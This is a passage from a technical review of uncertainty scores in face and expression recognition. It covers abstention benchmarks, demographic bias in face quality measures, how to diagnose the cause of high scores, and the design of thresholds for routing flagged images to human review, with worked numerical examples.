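A model can also decline to answer when the picture lacks the evidence. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this with science and engineering questions that include an image. They made 253 questions unanswerable, for instance by masking the relevant part of the image, and kept 300 answerable ones. Each model answered once with ordinary instructions and once with a warning about the consequences of a wrong answer:

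| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, ordinary | Declined, with warning | Accuracy on answerable questions, ordinary | Accuracy, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |

The warning made the models refuse much more often and lowered their accuracy modestly, so a model that rarely refuses under ordinary instructions may still be able to detect missing evidence. Even with the warning, each model answered more than half of the unanswerable questions. All three models now have successors.

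How often the model declined also depended on how the question or image had been changed. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of questions rewritten to ask for unavailable information, 43.3% of those with a blurred, darkened or partly covered image, and 26.2% of those with the evidence masked or cropped out. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that a model tends to attempt an answer when part of the evidence remains visible. A face with a hand over the mouth is a similar case, because the eyes and forehead are still visible.

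Many tests of this ability therefore provide little evidence about hidden faces. *Dr. No* (2026) describes how the UNK-VQA and MM-UPD collections create unanswerable questions largely by changing the question or the answer options. Such questions seem to be the easier kind to detect.

Madhusudhan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each question ten times and counted it as declining when no answer had a majority. This caught only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions, evidently because most of the ten runs can give the same unsupported answer. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell to 49.0%, and overall the method separated answerable from unanswerable questions worse than random abstention.

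The opposite mistake, a false alarm on a visible face, is also common. In *Chehre*, models could choose "None" if no label fitted the expression. Azari and colleagues counted how often a model put "None" among its top two answers when fewer than 20% of people had chosen it and at least one expression had a reasonably high rating. The rate was 3.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 18.2% for GPT-5.6-Terra and between 29% and 60% for the open models. They had already removed recordings with covered faces, so the study can't show how often the models would correctly choose "None" for a hidden face.

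### Does an explanation identify the defect?

An explanation such as "the mouth is covered" could be more useful than any of these numbers because it gives a cause that a person can check at a glance. An entropy of 0.97 bits could come from a covered mouth, blur or an ambiguous expression. But explanations help only if they are usually right. Borszukovszki and colleagues found that models sometimes mistook noisy photographs for pointillist paintings, which would lead a reviewer to treat a damaged photograph as artwork.

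The closest test on faces is *Q-Bench-Portrait* (2026), which checks 25 models' answers about the quality of 2,765 portraits against answers that experts reviewed. On technical defects such as blur, noise and poor exposure, the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 65.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 54.3%. Guessing would score about 35% on the simpler question types. The benchmark doesn't list covered faces among its technical defects, and for many of its sources the researchers kept only images in which a detector had found a visible face.

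Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026), in *DistortBench*, altered 100 general photographs in 27 ways at five severities, so they knew the right answers exactly. They asked 18 models to choose the type and severity of the distortion from four options. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, was right 61.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4 51.6%. On a sample of 256 images, the majority answer of three people with imaging experience was right 65.7% of the time. The models were best at Gaussian blur, with an average of 67%, and GPT-5.4 improved from 38.4% at the mildest severity to 72.9% at the strongest.

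The test's format makes these results hard to apply to flagging poor images. Every image had a defect, so the test can't measure how often a model would report a defect in a clean photograph. A model may also be able to pick the right answer from the options without using the image. In the paper's example, the options are mild Gaussian blur, moderate lens blur, moderate Gaussian blur and very strong JPEG compression. The correct answer is moderate Gaussian blur, the only option that shares its type with another option and its severity with a third.

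Both benchmarks use direct questions about defects. A model that recognises blur when asked may still not mention it when explaining why an expression is hard to read. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *DistortBench*, versions that reasoned step by step did worse in four of five comparisons. In *UEmo-D1* (2026), most models also recognised emotions more accurately when they chose a label without first writing out their reasoning.

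A model's written explanation may also have little connection to the confidence it states. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B describe what was visible, reason about it and then state its confidence in each part. When the researchers varied the written text, the stated confidence in the visual part barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases. Extra training meant to improve calibration raised that share to 70% to 79%. So if a model writes that the mouth is covered and gives a confidence of 60%, we can't assume that the covered mouth is the reason for the 60%.

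*Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tests emotion recognition when some of the input is impaired or missing. The best of its seven models, gemini-3.1-flash, had an F1 score (which combines missed and wrong labels) of only 46.61 out of 100. The models' written reasoning is harder to check than their labels. The researchers used Qwen3.5-Plus, which was also one of the models tested, to grade the reasoning for logic and factual grounding. Those grades are weaker evidence that a model reports missing input than a count of how often its explanations named the missing input would be.

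A more direct test, which none of these face studies ran, would show a model the same faces with and without a hand over the mouth, ask only for the expression and the reason for any doubt, and count how often the model mentions the hand in each group.

*FaceOracle* (2025) is a chat assistant that runs dedicated face-quality programs and uses their results and published standards to explain an image's quality. The explanation therefore doesn't depend only on what a language model generates about the picture, and researchers can test the programs separately on images with known defects.

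## Does a high score show that the input is difficult?

An image can be difficult in at least four ways: people may disagree about it, people may need a long look at it or get it wrong, many different models may fail on it, or only the model in use may fail on it. An image can be hard in one of these ways and easy in the others, so a high uncertainty score could correctly indicate one kind of difficulty and be misleading about the rest.

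In the 2019 study, a face turned away from the camera had one of the highest epistemic scores, although every annotator labelled it neutral. Judged by human disagreement, it was an easy face. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not time the annotators or try other models, so we don't know whether the face took people longer to label or was also difficult for other classifiers.

The table gives an imagined face for each kind of difficulty:

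| Kind of difficulty | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree | Spread of votes | A clear face that half of viewers call fear and half call surprise |
| People need time or make mistakes | Viewing time, or errors against a known answer | An upside-down face that everyone reads correctly after a few seconds |
| Many models fail | Errors of separately built models | An obvious drawn smile, given to models that all learned from photographs |
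| This model fails | Errors of the model in use | A sharp profile, given to the one model that saw no profiles in training |

People can agree on a wrong answer, so the amount of disagreement doesn't show how often they are mistaken. To count mistakes, researchers need an answer that doesn't come from the same votes. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) used wildlife photographs from Kenya that an expert and at least twelve volunteers had each labelled. The volunteers often mistook helmeted guineafowl for the more common vulturine guineafowl. FER+ has no expert labels, and if researchers treat its majority vote as the truth, they will count every minority vote as a mistake, even when the majority is wrong.

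The kinds of difficulty do often occur together. In the wildlife photographs, the networks' accuracy fell steadily as the entropy of the volunteers' votes rose. But this is a tendency over thousands of images, and a network may still fail on many clear ones.

### Other reasons for a high score

We can infer from a high score that an image is difficult only if other causes of high scores are rare or someone has ruled them out. Models are unsure about difficult images, but a model can also be unsure about an image for other reasons.

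A high score may instead mean that the image belongs to a group or shows a pose that was rare in training. Hockerts and colleagues isolated the effect of rarity on accuracy by changing the training data while keeping the test photographs the same. Some networks learned from 700 images of each of 17 species, and others learned from every available image. The largest of these unbalanced sets had 44,622 images of impala but only about 2% as many of warthogs. With the unbalanced sets, accuracy fell for six of the less common species, including warthogs, and rose for most of the common ones, usually by about 5 to 10 percentage points. These sets had at least as many different warthog photographs as the balanced set, so being rare relative to other species was enough to cause errors. The study did not measure uncertainty, however, and a network that learns to favour common species might make these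 errors with low uncertainty.

A clear face can also score high because of wrong or incomplete training labels, if it resembles training faces whose labels conflicted with the network's predictions. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with ordinary photographs, in which an intermediate layer of the network often confused flatfish with men, but not the reverse. Many of the flatfish pictures showed an angler holding up his catch. The pictures were fine, but their labels named only the fish.

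Removing every disputed image from the training set would be a mistake. Hockerts and colleagues trained some networks on images where all the volunteers agreed, and others on images where at least 66% did. The lower requirement let in more wrong labels but improved accuracy, most of all on test images that volunteers disagreed about. The researchers think this is because the networks were trained on more images of partly hidden, distant and badly lit animals.

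The score may also be imprecise. If the probability of fear varies between Monte Carlo dropout runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.02 for a hundred runs. An image near the threshold could therefore be flagged in one calculation and not in the next. Calculating the score again with different random numbers can show whether this happens.

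Finally, the program may have damaged the image before the model received it. Face programs usually find the face, rotate it upright, crop it and resize it. If the crop cuts off the mouth, the model may give a high uncertainty score because the cropped image is difficult, even though a reviewer who opens the original photograph will see a clear face.

These causes can make the same score mean different things for different faces. Imagine 2,000 faces, of which 200 are turned away from the camera. In both groups, 10% are hard for people to read, and the score flags 80% of those. It also flags 5% of the easy frontal faces and, because turned faces were rare in training, 40% of the easy turned ones:

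| Faces | Number | Hard faces flagged | Easy faces flagged | Share of flagged faces that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 1,800 | 144 | 81 | 64% |
| Turned away | 200 | 16 | 72 | 18% |
| All | 2,000 | 160 | 153 | 51% |

For turned faces, more than four in five flags are false alarms, though a developer who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that about half of the flags are right.

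### A low score does not show that the input is sound

A low score also doesn't prove that a particular face is easy to read. In the example, 40 of the 1,687 unflagged faces (2.4%) are hard to read. A low score is still useful, because it reduces the chance of a hard face from 10% to 2.4%.

The example also assumes that the score is high for most hard faces of every kind. It may be low for a whole kind, since models can be confident about images unlike anything in their training data. A processing fault can also lead to a low score. If a program crops the face of a smiling bystander instead of the person in the foreground, the model may confidently and correctly label the face as happy, but the label describes the wrong person.

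Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias*, found that the quality program FaceQnet tended to give its highest scores to Asian faces. Yet the two recognition networks in the study, FaceNet and ArcFace, missed more same-person pairs among Asian faces than in any other ethnic group. A high quality score was therefore a misleading sign of reliable recognition for this group.

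### Do quality scores differ between groups of people?

FaceQnet was one of four quality programs that Terhörst and colleagues tested. They used ColorFERET, with about 14,000 images of 1,200 people under controlled conditions, and Adience, with about 26,500 less controlled images of 2,200 people. They began by measuring how often the recognisers missed a same-person pair when they allowed false matches on one in 1,000 different-person pairs. Some of the results were:

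| Group | Pairs missed by FaceNet | Pairs missed by ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal view | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Profile | 31.0% | 12.3% |
| White | 10.8% | 2.6% |
| Black | 31.3% | 6.4% |
| Asian | 33.9% | 6.6% |
| Aged 0 to 2 | 80.0% | 18.8% |
| Aged 60 or over | 11.3% | 1.7% |

They then removed images below a rising quality threshold and recorded each group's share of those that remained. If quality scores are unrelated to group, the shares should stay about the same. With SER-FIQ, the dropout method, the shares of profiles, Black and Asian faces and children under seven all shrank. SER-FIQ was also the best of the four at predicting matching errors. It gave these faces low scores because the recogniser did badly on them, and biometric quality is supposed to measure how well the recogniser does on an image.

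The recogniser seems to matter more than the images used to train the quality program. One program, by Best-Rowden and Jain, was trained on a collection in which 80% of the faces were Black, but it still gave Black faces lower scores when it used ArcFace embeddings. Terhörst and colleagues attribute this to the recognisers, which were trained on mostly white faces, but they did not test this explanation by retraining a recogniser on a balanced collection.

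The study's summary, that groups with more recognition errors also get lower quality scores, is broader than its results. FaceQnet showed the opposite pattern for Asian faces, and a commercial program gave the ethnic groups similar scores, although it gave lower scores to faces in profile and young children. The study plots the differences without stating their size. It also compares groups without matching their photographs for lighting or pose, so some of the differences could come from how people were photographed.

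Babnik and Štruc (2022), in *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, instead measured how much removing the lowest-scoring images within each group reduces matching error. A program could be unfair by one test and fair by the other. If it subtracted ten points from every Black face's score, many more Black faces would fall below a fixed threshold. But the order of scores among Black faces would stay the same, so removing the lowest-scoring tenth of them would reduce matching error just as much as before.

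They used 20,000 images of 800 people, with equal numbers of men and women and of White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. For each group, they compared 100,000 same-person pairs and 300,000 different-person pairs. The table shows results for three of the eight methods with ArcFace. The values are scaled as in the earlier discard results, but relative to each group's own starting error, so 1 means no benefit and lower is better.

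| Method | White | Black | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-FIQA, trained to predict recognition quality | 0.376 | 0.527 | 0.512 | 0.493 |
| SER-FIQ | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.572 | 0.539 |
| NIQE, a general measure of visual quality | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.834 |

Removing the images that CR-FIQA rated worst reduced the error by an average of 62% for White faces and 47% for Black faces. NIQE gave almost equal improvements across the groups, but they were small. Across the study, the methods that worked best overall tended to favour White faces most. Differences between men and women were smaller, usually under 10%.

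One possible explanation is that more of the errors on Black, Asian and Indian faces involve clear photographs that the recogniser represents badly. Removing blurred or badly lit images would then prevent a smaller share of the errors. Babnik and Štruc did not test this, but they conclude that much of the bias comes from the recogniser. Among the methods designed for faces, SER-FIQ with FaceNet had the worst result, a value of 0.994 for Black faces, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a low score about which of those images would cause errors.

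Measures of individual defects seem to vary less between groups. In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) used OFIQ to test all the measures in the ISO/IEC 29794-5 standard on four collections of faces. They labelled the skin tones of 902 people by hand on a ten-tone scale, because no automatic method was reliable enough. They saw no clear differences by age or gender in any measure, and none by skin tone in the overall quality score. Only luminance mean (average brightness) and dynamic range (the spread between dark and light) differed clearly by skin tone, and both were lower for darker skin.

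These results also come from plots, without effect sizes or statistical tests. The age groups started at 20, so they left out the young children on whom the recognisers had done badly in 2020. The collection with the most reliable skin-tone labels has only 19 people.

A small difference in average scores can hide a large difference in flags. In *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment*, Dörsch, Schlett and colleagues (2024) propose measuring the difference in flags directly. Let $r_g(t)$ be the share of group $g$ that scores below threshold $t$. The mean discard gap over a set of thresholds $T$ is

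$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left[\max_g r_g(t) - \min_g r_g(t)\right]$$

In an invented example, three groups had average scores of 72.3, 83.7 and 90.4. A fairness measure based on the averages gave 0.93 out of a possible 1, which looks good. But the mean discard gap was about 0.7, so at a typical threshold the program would reject about 70 percentage points more of one group than of another. Real scores may overlap more than these. A developer with a fixed threshold can compare the groups' rejection rates at that threshold.

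### Poor lighting or a poor measure?

Some differences in scores between groups come from real differences in the photographs. If an automatic camera sets its exposure for a bright background, a dark-skinned face may lose detail that a lighter face in the same spot would keep. The low score is correct, and a longer exposure or a better-placed lamp would fix the problem. Rejecting the photograph without changing the lighting would make the same people come back repeatedly.

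Average brightness alone can't show whether a photograph is underexposed. On a scale from 0 to 255, a well-exposed photograph of a dark-skinned person and an underexposed photograph of a light-skinned person could both average 70. The first has all the detail a person or a recogniser needs. Kabbani and colleagues argue that a quality measure should not change because of skin tone alone, and by that standard the first photograph should get a good score.

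In a third case the photograph is fine and the measure predicts errors correctly, but the errors come from a recogniser that learned from too few similar faces. The three causes should leave different evidence:

| Cause of a group's lower scores | Can people read the faces? | Does the recogniser make more errors? | What should help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | Less well, because detail is missing | Yes | Better lighting or exposure |
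| A measure that confuses dark skin with a dark image | Yes | Not necessarily | A different measure |
| A recogniser trained on too few similar faces | Yes | Yes | More varied training data |

Several causes can affect a score at once. Dörsch and colleagues report that several programs for measuring underexposure and overexposure gave different results across six demographic groups compared by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The differences could come from the programs, the photographs or both. One collection used by Kabbani and colleagues deliberately includes each person in both good and bad lighting. Comparing results across skin tones in only the well-lit photographs would help separate the effects of the programs from those of the photographs.

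Pose is a similar problem with less serious consequences. A profile hides half of the face and may also be rare in the training data. In face recognition, Terhörst and colleagues do not consider it discriminatory to give profiles low quality scores. People can sometimes judge an expression without a frontal view, as they did with the face that everyone labelled neutral.

### How consistent are people?

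Human answers are the usual standard for deciding whether an image is difficult, but people don't always give the same answer twice. Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people to label small, poor-quality pictures as a man, woman, boy, girl or baby. A third of the pictures appeared twice, and many participants spread the work over several days. Participants gave a different label the second time for 17% of the repeated pictures. Carelessness explains little of this, because participants noticed at most two slips of their own in 100 images.

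The 17% is an average, and very different patterns could produce it. People would change their answers about that often if every picture had two plausible labels and they chose the likelier one about 91% of the time. They would also do so if a third of the pictures had two equally likely labels and they never changed their answers on the rest. The examples suggest that some pictures did have equally likely labels. For one picture of a boy, 71% of participants changed their answer, close to the 67% expected if they had picked at random among the three labels people used for it.

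These were judgments of age and sex, so the rate for expressions could be higher or lower. But repeated answers would also be useful for expressions because they reveal something that a single round of votes can't. Suppose that a face gets equal numbers of votes for fear and surprise:

| How people respond | Same person changes their answer | Two people give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half always say fear and half always say surprise | 0% | 50% |
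| Everyone picks one of the two at random each time | 50% | 50% |

In the first case people have firm but different readings, and in the second nobody is sure. The votes look the same.

People can confidently read the same face differently partly because they habitually favour different expression labels. In *PriorProbe*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) measured these habits in 55 people. In about a thousand trials each, participants either chose an expression for a computer-generated face or picked the face that best showed a given expression. The researchers used these choices to estimate how readily each person used each of seven labels, regardless of what the face looked like.

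The same people then labelled 65 photographs of celebrities for which ResEmoteNet, a well-performing expression network, gave every label a probability below 0.25. With seven labels, this means the entropy was above 2 bits, out of a maximum of 2.8. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether people also find flagged faces difficult.

ResEmoteNet's top label matched a participant's choice only 23.9% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The faces may have been so ambiguous that people chose different labels and no single answer could match them all, or people may have agreed with one another while the network was wrong. The share of participants who chose the same label for each face would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper's analysis concerns how well each model predicts individual choices.

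Adding each person's habits to the network's probabilities raised the match to 37.1% and improved it for 49 of the 55 people. This favours the first explanation, because habits should matter most when the face itself is ambiguous. Yan and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. These ratings correlated only weakly with the network's probability for the correct label (0.119, or 0.167 after adding the habits). However, all 65 faces had low probabilities, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. The experiment would be more informative about flags if it had included faces that the network was sure about.

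### Difficulty as viewing time

Some images are hard to recognize at a glance but easy with more time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), 24 people saw pictures of objects for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of coloured noise. They later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took 2.0 seconds on average to answer. The study describes the untimed task as very easy. The untimed answers alone would therefore make the pictures look easy, even if people could not recognize them from a brief glimpse.

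Viewing time can reveal this kind of difficulty. The minimum viewing time of an image is the shortest exposure at which people can reliably recognise it. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues use viewing time to calibrate the difficulty of whole image collections in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), which *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) cites. *How hard can it be?* (2017) instead bases its difficulty measurements for 11,540 photographs on how long people needed to decide whether a certain kind of object was present. This response time can also depend on clutter and the number of objects, so a slow answer doesn't necessarily mean the object itself was hard to recognise.

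*What Takes the Brain so Long* (Benoni, 2020) reports that people need much longer to recognise some images than others. Participants viewed image fragments that they could recognise, but not if the fragments were made slightly smaller or less sharp. They saw them for 0.2 to 2 seconds, with or without a mask (a second image that interrupts processing of the first), or for as long as they liked. With a mask, recognition kept improving with longer exposure. With unlimited time, people recognised the fragments about as often as they recognised complete objects shown for 50 milliseconds and then masked.

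For faces, viewing time could help distinguish a partly covered expression from an ambiguous one. If people need two seconds to read a face behind a hand but then agree, the image contains enough information and a better model might classify it correctly. Disagreement that remains after unlimited viewing suggests that the expression is ambiguous. These studies used objects, so researchers would have to measure viewing times for expressions separately.

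### Finding the cause of a high score

Comparing independently trained models is a simple first check. If one model gives a face a high uncertainty score and several others label it correctly with low uncertainty, the problem is probably in that model. If all the scores are high, the image may be difficult, but the models may also share a gap in their training. Fröhlich and colleagues found that otters and girls were among the five hardest of 100 categories for two very different networks, and suggested that some categories are intrinsically harder. However, both networks were trained on the same images and labels, so poor labels could have produced the same overlap. A stronger comparison uses models trained on different image collections, labelled by different people.

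New human votes can show whether a flagged face is difficult for people. The voters should see flagged and unflagged faces mixed together, without knowing which are which, because people who expect a difficult face may find ambiguity in an easy one. They should also label some faces twice. To detect processing faults, half of the voters could see the original photograph and the other half the exact crop that the model received. If only the voters who see the crop disagree with each other, the difficulty comes from the processing rather than the photograph.

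The most direct test is to change the suspected cause and leave everything else alone. Fröhlich and colleagues did this after noticing that their network confused maples with oaks, and that most maples in the collection had red or yellow leaves while most oaks had green ones. They recoloured the leaves in five pictures of each kind of tree. The network's top label changed for six of the ten pictures, and the probability it gave to "oak" fell for all five oaks. Ten pictures is a small sample. Recolouring can also leave traces of its own, so recolouring the sky in the same pictures would have been a useful control.

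One way to test whether poor image quality caused a face's high score is to restore the image or take another. If a photograph is too dark and a brighter one of the same person, with the same pose and expression, gets a low score, the lighting was probably the cause. People rarely hold an expression for long, but two cameras with different exposure settings, triggered together, would capture the same one. Restoring an old image with software is riskier, because a program that sharpens a blurred mouth may add a smile that wasn't there. The score would then fall even though the software hadn't recovered the real expression.

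Scores can also fall by chance. Suppose that every image had the same true score and that only random noise made some look higher. If we picked the highest tenth and measured them again without restoring them, their average would fall back to that of the whole collection. The test therefore needs a control group of flagged faces that we photograph or score again without restoring them. The restoration has worked only if the restored images' scores fall further than the controls' scores.

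Researchers can control for demographic group and pose by matching each flagged face with an unflagged one from the same group that has a similar pose and expression. They can then compare how much people disagree about each face and how long they take to judge it. In the earlier example with 2,000 faces, 18% of the flagged turned faces were hard, compared with 3.6% of the unflagged turned ones. The flag was therefore still informative among turned faces, even though most of those it flagged were not hard. If the two shares had been equal, the score would have been detecting only the pose.

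Comparing flagged and unflagged faces within each group can miss a problem that affects a whole group. If a camera underexposes nearly every dark-skinned face, both the flagged and the unflagged faces in that group will be too dark, and people may find them equally hard to read. To detect this, researchers also have to compare rejection rates between groups and photograph some of the same people again in better light.

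## How should flagged images be sent to human review?

Reviewers have limited time, so a developer has to decide how many images to flag, what to show with each one, and what to do once a reviewer finds the problem. The usual framework is selective prediction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) describes it with a confidence $c(x)$ for each input $x$ and a threshold $\tau$. The model answers if $c(x) \geq \tau$ and withholds its answer otherwise. A developer with an uncertainty score can use its negative as the confidence.

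### Error against the share of images answered

Two numbers describe what happens at a given threshold:

$$\text{coverage} = P\big(c(x) \geq \tau\big) \qquad \text{error} = P\big(\hat y(x) \neq y \mid c(x) \geq \tau\big)$$

Coverage is the share of images the model answers, and the error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting error against coverage for every threshold gives a curve. Suppose a classifier labels ten faces, and its wrong answers are the 4th, 8th, 9th and 10th most confident. Its error is 40% if it answers all ten, 14% if it answers the top seven, 25% if it answers the top four and 0% if it answers the top three. Error usually falls as coverage falls, but one confident mistake can push it back up, and at low coverage the error depends on very few images. A score unrelated to mistakes gives a roughly flat line.

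In face recognition, the decision concerns a pair of images, so the quality of one image tells only part of the story. Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022), in *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition*, calculate an uncertainty for the comparison itself. They run each image through the recogniser 100 times with dropout and record how much every feature varies. For embeddings $x$ and $y$ of length 1, the uncertainty of their cosine similarity is then

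$$\Delta = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(y_i^2\,\Delta_{x_i}^2 + x_i^2\,\Delta_{y_i}^2\right)}$$

where $\Delta_{x_i}$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$ of the first image. A feature that varies a lot matters only if the other image has a large value for it. With three recognisers and two collections of faces, the share of missed matches fell as Huber and colleagues removed the most uncertain comparisons. In some cases, though, a simpler rule did better: judge each pair by the worse of its two quality scores.

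### Setting the threshold

A developer can choose the confidence threshold using a validation set of labelled images not used in training. For example, to keep the error among answered images at or below 5%, the developer picks the lowest threshold that achieves this on the validation set. Inoshita and Ueno set both thresholds of their routing system this way, to reach a target such as a chosen rejection rate.

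A small validation set gives only a rough guarantee of the error rate. If the model answers 200 validation images and gets ten wrong, the measured error is 5%, but the true error could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%. The guarantee also no longer holds when the inputs change. When Inoshita and Ueno damaged their test faces as severely as they could, the accuracy of a single network fell from 85.1% to 60.8%, and its calibration error rose to 0.269. On those images, a confidence threshold chosen on clean faces would have let through far more mistakes than planned.

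The alternative is to base the number of flagged images on how many the reviewers have time to check. If they can look at 500 of every 10,000 images, the program flags the 500 with the highest uncertainty scores. This keeps the workload constant, but if a lens gets dirty and the number of bad images triples, the program still flags only 500. With a fixed threshold, the program may suddenly flag more images than the reviewers can handle.

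Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, combine the two approaches. Their model gives wildlife photographs a score from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal), and the program sends an image to a person if its score lies between two thresholds. They tried every pair of thresholds on a grid and kept the most accurate pair that stayed within a limit on the share of images people would review. With a limit of 1%, people would check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000. Bondi and colleagues estimate that this would take no more than 3 hours instead of 302, but the larger figure assumes ten seconds per image. They also estimate that an easy image takes one second, which would make the full job about 33 hours, still far more than 3.

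### A worked example

Suppose a collection of 10,000 images contains 300 damaged ones, and the uncertainty score finds damage with an AUROC of 0.70. This is about what Inoshita and Ueno's epistemic score achieved on average on the most severe damage. Assume that the scores of sound and damaged images form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

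$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.70) \approx 0.74$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. A threshold that flags 10% of the sound images lies 1.28 standard deviations above their centre, so it lies only 0.54 above the centre of the damaged ones. The share of damaged images above it is $1 - \Phi(0.54)$, or about 29%.

The program therefore flags 970 of the 9,700 sound images and 88 of the 300 damaged ones. Reviewers look at 1,058 images, of which one in twelve is damaged, and 212 damaged images pass unflagged. The table shows how this changes with a better score or more damage, still flagging 10% of the sound images:

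| AUROC | Damaged images in the collection | Damaged, flagged | Sound, flagged | Share of flags that are right | Damaged, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 300 | 88 | 970 | 8% | 212 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 139 | 970 | 13% | 161 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 211 | 970 | 18% | 89 |
| 0.70 | 3,000 | 884 | 700 | 56% | 2,116 |

When damaged images are ten times as common, most flags are correct, but the score is no better and still misses 71% of the damaged images. A developer who judged the score by the share of correct flags would wrongly think it had improved. When damage is rare, more than four in five flags are false alarms even at an AUROC of 0.90.

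The weakest score still beats chance, since 1,058 images picked at random would include only about 32 damaged ones. But it can't make a collection clean, because with an AUROC of 0.70 the program would have to flag about 7,100 of the 10,000 images to find 90% of the damaged ones.

The assumption about bell curves matters too. Suppose that 40% of the damaged images are blurred and score higher than every sound image, while the other 60% have covered faces and score just like sound images. The AUROC is again 0.70, because $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. Flagging 10% of the sound images now catches all the blurred images and a tenth of the covered ones, 138 in total instead of 88. The other 90% of the covered faces get through, however, and lowering the threshold finds them no faster than picking at random would. A developer should therefore measure the detection rate for each kind of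 damage at the threshold in use.

### Matching the action to the cause

A flag is useful only if someone can act on it, and the right action depends on what the reviewer finds:

| What the reviewer finds | What to do with this image | What to change in the system |
|---|---|---|
| A covered or blurred face | Take another picture, or mark the expression as unreadable | Improve the camera or the instructions |
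| A clear face with more than one reasonable reading | Report the spread of readings | Collect several votes for such faces |
| A drawing outside the system's scope | Decline to label it | Add a check for drawings |
| A clear face from a group that was rare in training | Have people label it | Add training images of that group and test again |
| A bad crop of a good photograph | Crop it again | Fix the face detector |

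A response that doesn't match the cause of the uncertainty wastes effort or does harm. For example, if uncertainty is high because the training data contained few similar faces, requesting a new photograph burdens someone whose first photograph was fine.

A face can be both partly covered and hard to read, and it makes sense to deal with the covering first. If a hand hides part of a face that could show either fear or surprise, another picture without the hand may settle which it is. If people still disagree about the uncovered face, the program should report both readings.

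One reviewer can usually tell whether a hand covers the mouth, but can't settle which expression is right when ten people have split five to five, because the reviewer's label is only an eleventh vote. If half of all viewers would say fear and half would choose another label, the recorded answer would depend on which reviewer saw the image.

A single label can even be worse than the output it replaces. If individual votes split evenly between fear and surprise, a prediction of 0.5 for each has an expected Brier score of 0.5. A label that gives fear a probability of 1 has an expected score of 1.0, twice as bad. Several independent labels at least reveal the split. Two reviewers will agree on such a face half the time and hide the ambiguity, but five will all agree only about 6% of the time. If the program must output one label, a senior reviewer could break the tie, but that would only be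 a way to choose an answer, not evidence about the face.

### When is a person more likely to be right?

Uncertainty scores estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. Whether to involve a person also depends on how likely the person is to be right. Systems that take both into account are said to learn to defer. Ideally, such a system sends image $x$ to a person when

$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) - P(\text{model right} \mid x) > k$$

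where $k$ is the cost of a review, expressed as a gain in accuracy. If the model has a 60% chance of labelling a dark photograph correctly and a reviewer has a 55% chance, a review makes the result worse, however uncertain the model is. With a clear drawing, the model might have a 70% chance and the reviewer a 98% chance, so a review is worth much more. Bondi and colleagues describe earlier methods that train one model both to predict and to defer. They point out that such work usually estimates people's accuracy from labels made without any AI system, and so assumes that people behave the same way when they know a model has passed them a case.

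Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption with 198 people recruited online, using photographs their model had deferred. Each participant judged whether an animal was present in 80 images. For every image, the participant saw the model's prediction, a notice that the model had deferred, both, or neither. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

When shown neither the notice nor the prediction, participants were right 58.4% of the time. The notice alone raised this to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest the notice made people expect a hard image and concentrate more. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall, from 60.2% to 57.8%.

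Showing participants only the prediction hurt their accuracy most when the prediction was wrong. On those images, they were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. They also followed the model more often when they were less sure of their own answer. These effects are a problem for reviewing flagged images, because both the model and the reviewer are likely to be unsure.

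The experiment may exaggerate the harm of showing reviewers the model's prediction. The model was right on nine of the ten practice examples, which gave participants reason to trust it too much later. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help whenever the model was right on more than about 63% of the reviewed images. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred in the full test collection, so the average loss there would be less than one point.

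People and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of images the model had labelled correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Sending these images to one more person adds little, and a better picture would help more.

### What clinicians did when a model withheld its answer

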